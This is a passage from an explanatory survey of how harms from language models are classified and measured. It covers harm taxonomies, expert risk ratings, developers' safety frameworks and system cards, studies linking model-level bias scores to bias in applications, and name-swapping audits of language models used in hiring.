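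The schemes differ on whether poor service counts as discrimination. Weidinger's and the repository's categories classify it as discrimination from the start, while Shelby and colleagues treat it as a separate harm that can lead to an allocative one. The difference affects when an evaluator stops, as an example with invented numbers shows.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 eligible people write to the chatbot in the standard language and 1,000 in the dialect. It correctly tells 900 of the first group and 800 of the second that they qualify, so the accuracy gap is 10 percentage points. Half of those who get a wrong answer try again and succeed, and the other half never claim the benefit. So 50 standard writers and 100 dialect writers do extra work to get the right answer, and the same numbers lose the benefit. If an official phoned everyone the chatbot turned away, nobody would lose the benefit,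 but the accuracy gap would still be 10 points. An accuracy test would therefore miss this difference in harm. Researchers could detect it by following people to see whether they get the benefit, but that takes months and needs the agency's cooperation.

Sorting by effect has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't help the agency find the fault. The chatbot might misunderstand the dialect because its training data contained little of it. Or it might understand the dialect but give shorter and less helpful answers because it associates the dialect with less capable people, as in the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues. Under Weidinger's scheme these are two risks, poor performance and stereotyping. An evaluator could tell them apart by having the chatbot restate each question in standard language before answering. If the restatements are correct and the answers are still worse, misunderstanding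 isn't the cause.

The repository has a separate classification for causes, which records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after launch. These categories can depend on who describes the harm. Most people would say the AI caused the chatbot's errors unintentionally and after launch, but if the agency tested the chatbot only in the standard language, one could just as well say that a human caused the problem before launch.

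### Objections to the taxonomies

All three groups of researchers concede that their categories overlap. Weidinger and colleagues report that GPT-3 often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia. They count this as evidence of exclusion, but it is also a wrong answer, so the 2021 version refers readers to the misinformation section. Shelby and colleagues list "alienation" under two of their five types.

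Overlapping categories matter little when someone uses a list to look for problems, but they make counts unreliable. Slattery and colleagues put each entry in the single most relevant category. One person usually made that choice, and nobody outside the team has checked whether others would sort the entries the same way. A document about poor service for minorities could easily have been put under "unfair discrimination", in which case the 16% figure for unequal performance is too low.

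Weidinger's areas also mix causes with effects. One area covers harm from users with bad intentions, another covers harm from conversational use, and a third covers damage to society. A chatbot that wins a lonely person's trust and then talks them into a fraudulent investment belongs in all three if such fraud is common enough to damage society. The repository's separate classification of causes was meant to fix this, but it records only the cause given in each document. In those documents, 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination were attributed to an AI system and 13% to people. Yet people choose the training text and decide when a product is ready, and Bender and colleagues' main complaint was about those decisions.

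#### Lists without weights

None of the three schemes rates how likely or how serious a risk is. Slattery and colleagues call this a limitation, and some of them have since tried to remedy it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Verdo and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate the 24 subdomains in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants typically see the group's answers and can revise their own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts expected the worst harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Discrimination was not among the top five.

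They also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes new precautions. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These are opinions, and they are hard to interpret because the categories overlap. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

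If a single event, such as a cyberattack using a highly capable model, could count under most of the headings, the chance might be little more than 10%. The published ratings are consistent with either possibility.

Ranking by total damage also puts harm to small groups near the bottom. If our benefits chatbot cost 100,000 dialect speakers $10,000 each, the loss would be $1 billion. That is a hundredth of the threshold for a catastrophe, but some of those people might well lose their homes. The experts did rate unequal treatment and civil rights among ten areas of harm, and they considered health care highly vulnerable to discrimination. But anyone who reads only the top five would underestimate how much discrimination matters to the people it harms.

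#### Experts and the people affected

Bender and colleagues had advised developers to consult the people a system will affect, but Weidinger and colleagues drew their list from workshops among DeepMind researchers and a literature review. They warn that some stereotypes may be knowable only through fieldwork or the experience of the groups concerned, and in 2021 they hoped to involve such groups later. Shelby and colleagues gave priority to harms that marginalised people had described, and they quote several of these people. But they took the quotations from academic studies, and they acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect European views of the world and leave out the work of community campaigners. The repository accepts only documents in English.

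The Delphi study repeats the pattern. Its panel of professors, officials and risk managers judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the study had no separate panel of people harmed by automated decisions. Such people would be better placed to notice that a benefits chatbot wears applicants down, though they may be no better at estimating the chance of a cyberattack.

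#### The case for a list

Defenders can reply that a list is meant to keep people from forgetting risks, not to rank them. Weidinger and colleagues describe their work as structured foresight, and Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The average document in their collection covers only eight of the 24, so a team that relied on a single document would probably miss many risks.

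A list also helps people notice when fixing one problem makes another worse. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of filters for toxic language, which can make a model work worse for some groups, a problem that a team measuring only toxicity would miss.

This reply is convincing up to a point, but a checklist can then be judged by what it leaves out. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a fair test. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues anticipated that people would trust human-like systems too much, and mentioned users' psychological vulnerabilities. But they were concerned mostly with unsafe reliance and with companies extracting private information, and did not quite describe emotional dependence. The repository's current definition of overreliance, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes "emotional or material dependence". Shelby and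 colleagues also warn that any fixed list may discourage people from imagining harms that aren't on it.

### Which categories have tests

Categories of harm are of little use if nobody measures the harms, a problem Weidinger and others examined in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They distinguished tests of a model's output from studies of people using it and studies of its wider effects on society. Most of the tests they surveyed looked only at output, and mostly at text. In the case of the benefits chatbot, this meant there were many ways to score its answers but few to find out which users gave up. The tests also clustered around a few harms, and several other areas had hardly any.

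The most detailed recent survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) by Anka Reuel and colleagues, suggests that the gap remains and that developers are doing less to close it. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations by outsiders. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and unequal performance more thoroughly, but they can't report what only the developer knows, such as where the training data came from or how the workers who filter content are treated.

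Developers now publish two kinds of safety document, and the older categories of harm appear mainly in one of them. The other kind, safety frameworks, sets out which abilities would require a company to add protections or delay a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research and loss of control. Malicious use is the only one of Weidinger's six areas with a substantial place in these frameworks, even though the taxonomy originated at DeepMind. Neither framework makes discrimination, at any measured level, a reason to delay a release.

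The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several large developers signed in 2025, similarly requires them always to assess four risks for their most capable models: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination, but they can largely decide for themselves whether such a risk is serious enough to pursue.

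The second kind of document is the system card, a report on the tests a developer ran before releasing a model. Many of the older categories still appear in these cards, usually without reference to the taxonomies. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (August 2025) has results on forbidden content, false statements, health questions, performance in different languages, and bias. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes tests of political even-handedness and social bias. Both companies tested for social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer.

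Some categories have become more prominent. After public concern and lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before each release. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says companies also use the taxonomies internally for risk assessments and governance frameworks, though outsiders can't see what difference this makes.

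Dialect has had no similar boost. The GPT-5 card compares scores on exam questions across languages, including Yoruba, but not across dialects of English. An agency choosing a model for its benefits chatbot would have to run the dialect comparison itself.

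## Whether bias measured in a model predicts harm in use

A bias score in a system card describes a model on its own, before anyone applies it to a particular task. The score alone does not show whether a system built on the model will treat people unfairly or be safe to use. People often infer from a bad score that any such system will be unfair, and Bender and colleagues reason this way about software that classifies text. Companies that buy a model may infer from a good score that it is safe to use.

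Take again the screening tool that scores applications from 1 to 10 for a recruiter, and suppose it rejects everything below 6. A laboratory test has shown that the model associates a certain dialect with laziness. For this to cost someone an interview, four more things must be true:

1. The task brings out the association. This could happen if the model judges cover letters, but hardly if it only checks who has a driving licence.
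2. The instructions and the other software let it through. The employer might remove the cover letters first, for example.
3. The effect moves somebody across the cut-off. A fall from 6 to 5 ends an application, while a fall from 9 to 8 changes nothing.
4. The people who act on the output don't correct it. A recruiter who also reads some of the rejected applications might.

Bias can also increase at each step, since the recruiter may have prejudices that the model lacks. Researchers have tested parts of this chain by measuring bias both in a model and in a system built with it.

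### From word associations to applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that they knew of no earlier research confirming a link between bias measured in a model and bias in its applications. They measured bias in the model with Caliskan and colleagues' Word Embedding Association Test, which compares the angles between embeddings. They counted 34 papers from 2020 alone that used the test or a version of it for whole sentences.

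They used the embeddings in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to and in systems that detect hate speech on Twitter, in English or Spanish. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system of the first kind may fail to link "she" to the farmer. For both kinds, they measured bias in the application as a gap between groups in precision (how many of the system's positive answers are right) or recall (how many of the true cases it finds).

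The researchers then altered the embeddings to make them more or less biased, retrained the application and took both measurements again, across hundreds of models. In most conditions the two measures did not rise and fall together, as they should have if biased embeddings made biased applications. The pronoun task showed a moderate positive correlation with one type of embedding, word2vec, and none with another, fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship, though for recall one method of altering the embeddings gave a positive correlation and the other a negative one. Gender bias in the Spanish detector showed no positive correlation.

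In the unaltered English detectors, the choice of embedding algorithm, which few people would think of as a fairness decision, reversed the direction of the bias. Both types of embedding were trained on tweets, but with fastText the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, and with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Part of the problem was that the two measures did not concern the same bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) corrected this by repeating the analysis with words taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. A model-level measure can therefore predict bias in an application when the two are closely matched and the task depends fairly directly on the association it measures.

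Such a match can easily disappear when the two measurements use different datasets. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation that some of the same researchers had found earlier, when they took both measurements on the same dataset. With a different dataset for the model-level measurement, r² fell to 0.025, so one measure explained 2.5% of the variation in the other. The second result is more relevant to an employer, whose applications will never be the dataset on which a developer tested the model.

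### Short tests and realistic tasks

Chatbots are more complex than word embeddings, and researchers can test their behaviour directly. But a test of behaviour can still be far from anything people do with a model. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) call such tests "trick tests" and include BBQ, the set of questions that several developers use, among their examples. They point out that few users would ask a chatbot to guess whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at maths.

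Lum and colleagues compared a standard test of gender bias with three more realistic tasks. In the standard test, a model sees a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of male and female words coming next. In the realistic tasks, it writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an imaginary accountant for product designers, or a short exercise about an accountant for people learning English. They used 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female, and summarised the results in three ways:

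neutrality = average of |share male − share female|

skew = average of (share male − share female)

stereotype = average of (share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it)

These formulas can give different results for the same model. If a model makes every character male, neutrality and skew are both 1, but stereotype is 0 because the male nurses cancel out the male engineers. If it makes every engineer male and every nurse female, neutrality and stereotype are both 1, but skew is 0.

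The table gives the rank correlation between the standard test and each realistic task. A value of 1 means the test and the task rank the models in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Profiles for designers | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

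The average is 0.12. Someone who used the standard test to choose the least biased model would have chosen wrongly in all nine cases.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the comparison covered only seven models, all versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Choosing at random would also produce nine wrong choices out of nine about a quarter of the time. Lum and colleagues conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify relying on the standard tests.

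They also found that the realistic tasks barely predicted each other, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes to replace bad tests with better ones. Across nine models, including GPT-4, the average correlations between tasks were 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. A teacher who wants balanced English exercises would learn little from a study of bedtime stories, even though both involve the same model, occupations and kind of bias.

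#### Faulty questions

Some tests predict little because they are badly made. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four widely used sets of paired sentences. The title comes from an item that begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon". The model must then choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars in the football team. The dataset labels this a test of racial stereotypes. In another pair, the choice is between a Scottish and an American horse winning a race. A third pair contrasts "Vince was poor" with "Vince was rich", each followed by "so he had very little money".

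Four of the researchers checked samples from each set for such faults.

| Test set | Share with no fault | Share with no fault, or only basic ones such as typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, word choice | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentence choice | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, needs knowledge of the world | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

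Proofreading would not make the sets in the first three rows reliable, since their shares hardly rise when basic errors are ignored. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used WinoBias to measure bias in their pronoun application, so one of their application-level measures was unreliable.

Unreliable measures make a real relationship look weaker. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

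If the true correlation is 0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.3. The low correlations in these studies are therefore compatible with a moderate link between a model's associations and its behaviour. This possibility matters for research, but it doesn't help an employer, who has only the unreliable scores to go on.

### The abstraction error

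Even a perfect test of a model would leave out the people around it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace this omission to how programmers learn to describe a component: by its inputs and outputs, ignoring everything else, so that they can reuse it elsewhere. They call it an abstraction error to treat fairness this way, because they see fairness as a property of courts, employers and other institutions, not of the software those institutions use.

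Their main example is software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its developer may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a certain level if the court uses the recommended thresholds. But judges decide whom to release, and they may follow the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others. In an invented example, the software recommends release for 70% of both Black and white defendants, and a judge overrules that advice for 15% of the Black defendants and 5% of the white ones. The court then releases 59.5% of Black and 66.5% of white defendants, although the software recommended release at the same rate for both.

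Moving software to a new setting can cause the same problem, because the errors that matter may differ. When a CV filter wrongly rejects someone, that person loses the chance of an interview, while a wrong acceptance means one more interview for the employer. In a criminal court, wrongly classifying someone as dangerous may keep them in jail. There is no formula for how much weight each error deserves, and even two courts may need different answers.

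Selbst and colleagues go further and say that calling software fair without regard to its setting is a category error. That seems too strong. Road safety depends on drivers, roads and cars together, yet engineers can sensibly test brakes separately because they know how braking distance affects accidents. For language models, the studies by Goldfarb-Tarrant and by Lum suggest that nobody yet has comparable knowledge of how a bias score affects decisions.

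General-purpose models make the difficulty worse, since their developers don't know most of the settings where people will use them. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, conclude that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such a system in advance. They propose instead specifying the responsibilities of the company that provides the system and the organisation that deploys it. This division makes sense, because only the deploying organisation knows the cut-off and who reads the results.

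### What ChatGPT tells people with different names

OpenAI can observe a great deal of real ChatGPT use. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time it had a name available in about 15% of chats.

The researchers sorted 1.1 million English requests, made by paying users in late 2023 and early January 2024, into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then compared pairs of new answers written for users with different names. It labelled whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. The researchers hid which answer had gone to whom because, in early trials that revealed it, GPT-4o had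 labelled almost any difference harmful.

Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so the researchers subtracted one rate from the other:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

One request asked for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT chose between the two at random with equal odds. In a quarter of the pairs of answers, the woman would get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse, so the net rate, the difference between the two, would be 0. If it chose education for 60% of women and 40% of men, the rates would be 36% and 16%, for a net rate of 20%. The answers did differ by name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

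For random requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. Stories had the highest rates, presumably because they are the most open-ended task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, exceeded 2% on stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race.

They also tested four models before reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. On 19 selected tasks, the finished models produced roughly 3 to 12 times fewer harmful stereotypes than the unfinished versions. For example, when asked what 44:4 is, the unfinished GPT-4o mini output an explanation about adults and infants for "Melissa" and one about chromosomes for "Anthony". The finished version answered 11 for both.

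With 2.5 billion requests a day and a name available for 15% of them, even a rate of 0.1% would amount to 375,000 cases a day. This is a rough upper limit, since the rate refers to pairs of answers. Most of the people affected would never notice, because they don't see the answer that a person with another name would have received.

#### Who measured, and what they could not see

OpenAI's staff tested OpenAI's models on private conversations that outsiders can't obtain, using another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, as the judge. To check the judge, they asked people to rate some pairs of answers to publicly available requests. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Models from Meta and Anthropic did not agree with people much better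 overall. The gender results are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the rates of racial stereotyping may be low partly because GPT-4o fails to recognise some of it.

The method also excludes some of the most likely sources of unequal treatment. Every comparison uses the same request and changes only the user's name. Real users with different backgrounds also write differently and ask about different things, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect whether a model reacts to either difference. A model with the covert dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found could score perfectly. The study covered only the first message of a conversation, two genders and four racial groups.

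It also measured stereotypes, not harm, and we can learn little from it about hiring or lending, where the person affected isn't the user. OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited automating such high-stakes decisions.

### Bias scores since then

The later tests are less ambitious in this respect. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI used 500 prompts to test GPT-5 for political slant, not for its treatment of different groups. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes software that writes realistic questions and keeps changing them to find the subjects where a model's answers are most biased. For sex, one such subject was parental care. The questions can state a person's group or hint at it with a first name. This is a good way to find biased answers, but because the software searches for them, its results can't show how often an ordinary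 user would encounter one.

Developers' own reports are of little help to buyers. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) summarises the results on bias as similar to those of Anthropic's previous models, and the card for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, describes that model as comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. A buyer can infer from these comparisons that the model has not become noticeably worse on the company's tests, but not how it will treat applicants. Models with high scores are also hard to tell apart, and they may still have hidden biases, as Bai and colleagues showed with GPT-4.

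Even a detailed score can be hard to interpret. One model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists age as the worst category in BBQ, with an accuracy of 0.75 on ambiguous questions and a bias score of −0.56. In BBQ's usual scoring, a negative score means that the model's wrong answers mostly went against the stereotype. The usual formula multiplies the score by the error rate, so at this accuracy the score could not go below −0.25. The card must be using a different formula or scale, so its score can't be compared with other models' scores. The card also lists "None" under the participation of groups that the model might harm.

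### The same bias at different cut-offs

An organisation that uses a model to select people can measure the result directly. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Selbst and colleagues stress that such evidence is only the first step in a legal argument. The employer can reply that its selection method is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

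The ratio depends on how selective the employer is as well as on the model. Suppose that two groups are equally qualified, but a biased model gives one of them slightly lower scores. The scores in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If *t* is the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the better-scoring group's average, then

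impact ratio = [1 − Φ(t + d)] / [1 − Φ(t)]

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. The table uses a gap of 0.1 standard deviations and 10,000 applicants from each group.

| Share of better-scoring group selected | Cut-off (t) | Selected from better-scoring group | Selected from other group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.28 | 9,000 | 8,813 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0 | 5,000 | 4,602 | 0.92 |
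| 5% | 1.64 | 500 | 405 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 100 | 76 | 0.76 |

The model is the same in every row. The ratio falls because, when the cut-off is higher, a larger share of the people who would pass without the shift score only just above the cut-off. The shift makes 8% of them fail when the employer selects half of the better-scoring group, and 24% when it selects 1%.

A gap of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups' scores is easy to overlook. A random member of the lower-scoring group would still outscore a random member of the other group 47% of the time, and a test comparing two separate samples would need about 1,600 people in each to detect the gap reliably. But an employer who selected only the top 1% of scorers would fail the four-fifths rule. If a much more biased model produced a gap of 0.25, an employer who selected half of the higher-scoring group would just pass. A nearly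 unbiased model can therefore reduce a group's chances more in one use than a clearly biased model does in another.

The other steps matter as much as the cut-off. If the employer averages the model's score with an interview score that is unbiased, independent and equally variable, the impact ratio in the bottom row rises from 0.76 to 0.83. A bias may also not affect the decision at all. Eloundou and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Morehouse and others in which GPT-4 associated occupations with genders, but this had little effect on how it evaluated cover letters.

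The impact ratio can also mislead. It is worst in the bottom row, where 24 people lose a place because of the bias, and much better in the second row, where 398 do. In the top row the ratio is almost perfect, but the model rejects 11.9% of one group and 10% of the other, so members of the first group are 19% more likely to be turned down. Comparing rejection rates is more informative when nearly everyone qualifies for something essential, such as a benefit. With only 1,000 applicants from each group, the model in the bottom row would select about 10 people from one group and 8 from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

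The four-fifths test also ignores the order of the people selected. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared a system's ranking of CVs with its rankings of nine altered versions. All nine passed a four-fifths test based on how much of the original top ten stayed there, but measures of the order showed differences. An applicant who drops from second place to ninth remains in the top ten, so the ratio doesn't change, but a recruiter who reads only the first five CVs won't interview them.

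## Evidence from hiring

Recruiters work largely from text, which makes hiring an obvious use for language models and a convenient one to test.

### How employers use the models

Language models have four main uses in recruitment. Search software turns a job description and a collection of CVs into embeddings, then retrieves the CVs whose embeddings are closest to that of the job description. A chat model ranks applicants by reading their CVs and giving each one a score, a yes or no, or a place in a list. A model can also summarise an application for a recruiter, or interview the applicant.

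The largest of several recent surveys comes from SHRM, an American human resources (HR) association. It questioned 1,908 HR workers in December 2025, and 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. Among very large employers, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with about a third of small and midsize ones. A later SHRM summary (2026) lists CV screening and matching candidates to jobs among the common uses.

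Companies that sell hiring products report higher figures. Resume Genius, a CV-writing service, surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers for a 2026 report. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process*, 79% used AI, including 35% who used it to screen or rank applicants and 32% who used it to find them. ICIMS, which sells recruitment software, found that 69% of companies used AI but only 18% used it broadly across hiring. *Employers are Using AI to Interview You* (Mearian, 2025) cites a survey by the testing company TestGorilla in which 21% of American organisations used generative AI for at least the first round of interviews.

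Some of the gap between 27% and 79% probably comes from how the question was asked. A manager who asks a chatbot to tidy up a job advertisement is using AI, even if the employer has never adopted it. "AI" can also include older software that matches keywords, so the share using language models is lower by an unknown amount. There is no good figure for summarising, which a recruiter can do with any chatbot without telling anyone.

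The surveys also disagree about how much the software decides. In the Resume Genius survey, 6% of managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In another survey, reported by HR Dive, 35% of companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage of hiring. Both figures could be right if a person approves most of those rejections. The software's influence would then depend largely on how carefully that person checks them.

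### How an audit study works

An audit study changes only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran one on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district:

1. They took 801 applications, each with a CV and the transcript of a recorded interview, and removed names, pronouns, colleges and other clues to race or gender.
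2. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by inserting a new name and matching pronouns. They also inserted one of three similar Texas universities at random.
3. They asked the models to guess each invented applicant's race and gender, to check that the names worked. In most cases the guesses matched the intended group over 90% of the time.
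4. They gave the models the job requirements and one version at a time, and asked for a summary and several ratings, ending with a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.
5. They compared the average recommendations for each group.

The eight versions describe equally qualified people, so a consistent difference in their ratings must come from the altered details. Comparing the real applicants' ratings could not show this, because one group might have had more experience.

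If a model answers only yes or no, the evidence comes from pairs in which the two versions get different answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5 24,024 pairs of identical candidates, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. It advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap was

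(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

In the other 94% of pairs the name made no difference. If names had no effect, the 1,396 split decisions should have divided about evenly, and the count on each side would rarely have differed from 698 by more than 40.

### What the audits found

The audits disagree about which group the models favour. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found a strong preference for White names. Gaebler's team found a slight preference for women and minority applicants. A 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues, which they summarise on VoxDev, found that models favoured women but marked down Black men. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that adding details about the employer could make a bias appear. *Can AI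 Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no consistent effect of names in four recent models.

| Study | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models built on Mistral-7B | 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions; the closest 10% of CVs count as selected | White names preferred in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6%; male names in 51.9%, female names in 11.1% |
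| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models, later 11 | 801 teaching applications in 8 versions, rated 1 to 5 | Women and minorities ahead, by a few percentage points in hiring rates |
| An and colleagues, on VoxDev | Several leading chat models | About 361,000 invented CVs | Women ahead, Black men behind |
| Karvonen and Marks | 7 main models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | 111 CVs from information technology, with and without company details | Almost no gap without the details; with them, Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points |
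| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 Black–White pairs per model, yes or no | GPT-3.5: White names ahead by 2.1 points; the other 13: no clear gap, or Black names ahead by 0.4 to 3.0 points |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India, with surnames linked to caste; a parallel test with American surnames | Little or no overall effect |

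The largest number in the table, 85.1%, is a share of statistical tests, each for one model and one occupation, not a share of applicants. A barely significant gap counts as much as a huge one. The figure therefore shows that the preference for White names was widespread among these models, but not how many interviews anyone would lose because of it.

In the 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues, nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after a correction for the number of models tested. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. The newest OpenAI model in the audit, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, while GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points.

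### Why the results conflict

One reason is that developers train embedding models to place related texts close together, but usually don't train them to treat people equally. A name at the top of a CV shifts the embedding a little, which can move a CV near the cutoff into or out of the top 10%. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each CV down to a name and a job title, so that the name made up more of the text, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85%. Chat models, by contrast, go through post-training that is partly meant to remove such effects.

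An employer might use both types, one to search for candidates and the other to score them. In a hypothetical example, a search retrieves 12% of White candidates and 8% of equally qualified Black candidates, and a chat model then advances 30% of the retrieved White candidates and 33% of the retrieved Black candidates. Overall, 3.6% of White candidates and 2.6% of Black candidates pass both stages. An audit of the chat model alone would find a bias in favour of Black candidates, although the hiring process as a whole puts them at a disadvantage.

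#### Names

Names differ in how common they are as well as in the race they suggest. Wilson and Caliskan first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to mirror the American population. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with Black names preferred in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was. This weakens the case that they had learned a racial prejudice, but applicants with rare names, who are more likely to be Black, could still be at a disadvantage.

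Having a name on a CV at all can also affect its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes an audit that used CVs with no name as a control. Some models scored named CVs lower than the control, and others scored them higher. One version of Gemini marked down an underqualified CV whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. A study that only compared the three groups could easily have missed this.

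Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because the rest of an application also contains clues to race and gender. Gaebler's team removed names, pronouns and colleges, and found that software could still predict race and gender well and that the selection rates of the real applicants barely changed. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), extended the study to 11 models. According to its *Supplemental Material*, changing the name and related details moved hiring rates by only a few percentage points. Yet when the models rated the real applications, almost all of them produced impact ratios that could raise concern under the four-fifths rule for at least one cut-off. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences in qualifications, or chance in a small sample, but a name-swapping audit would miss any that came from how people write or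 where they have worked.

#### Instructions and context

Anthropic's earlier tests on Claude 2 suggested that a reminder about discrimination largely prevents biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks included such a reminder in every prompt, using four different wordings, and it seemed to work when the prompts had no company details. Then they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all advanced Black candidates at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than White candidates.

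Asking the models to reason before answering removed this gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but deleting it made little difference, and they did not establish the cause. Even this more realistic test lacked the detailed job descriptions that nearly every employer would provide.

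They had more success changing the model directly. They found the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and set them to a neutral midpoint whenever the model read a CV. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in four open models, with only a small loss of general ability in most of them. An employer that rents a closed model over the internet can't make such a change itself.

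#### Scores, decisions and rankings

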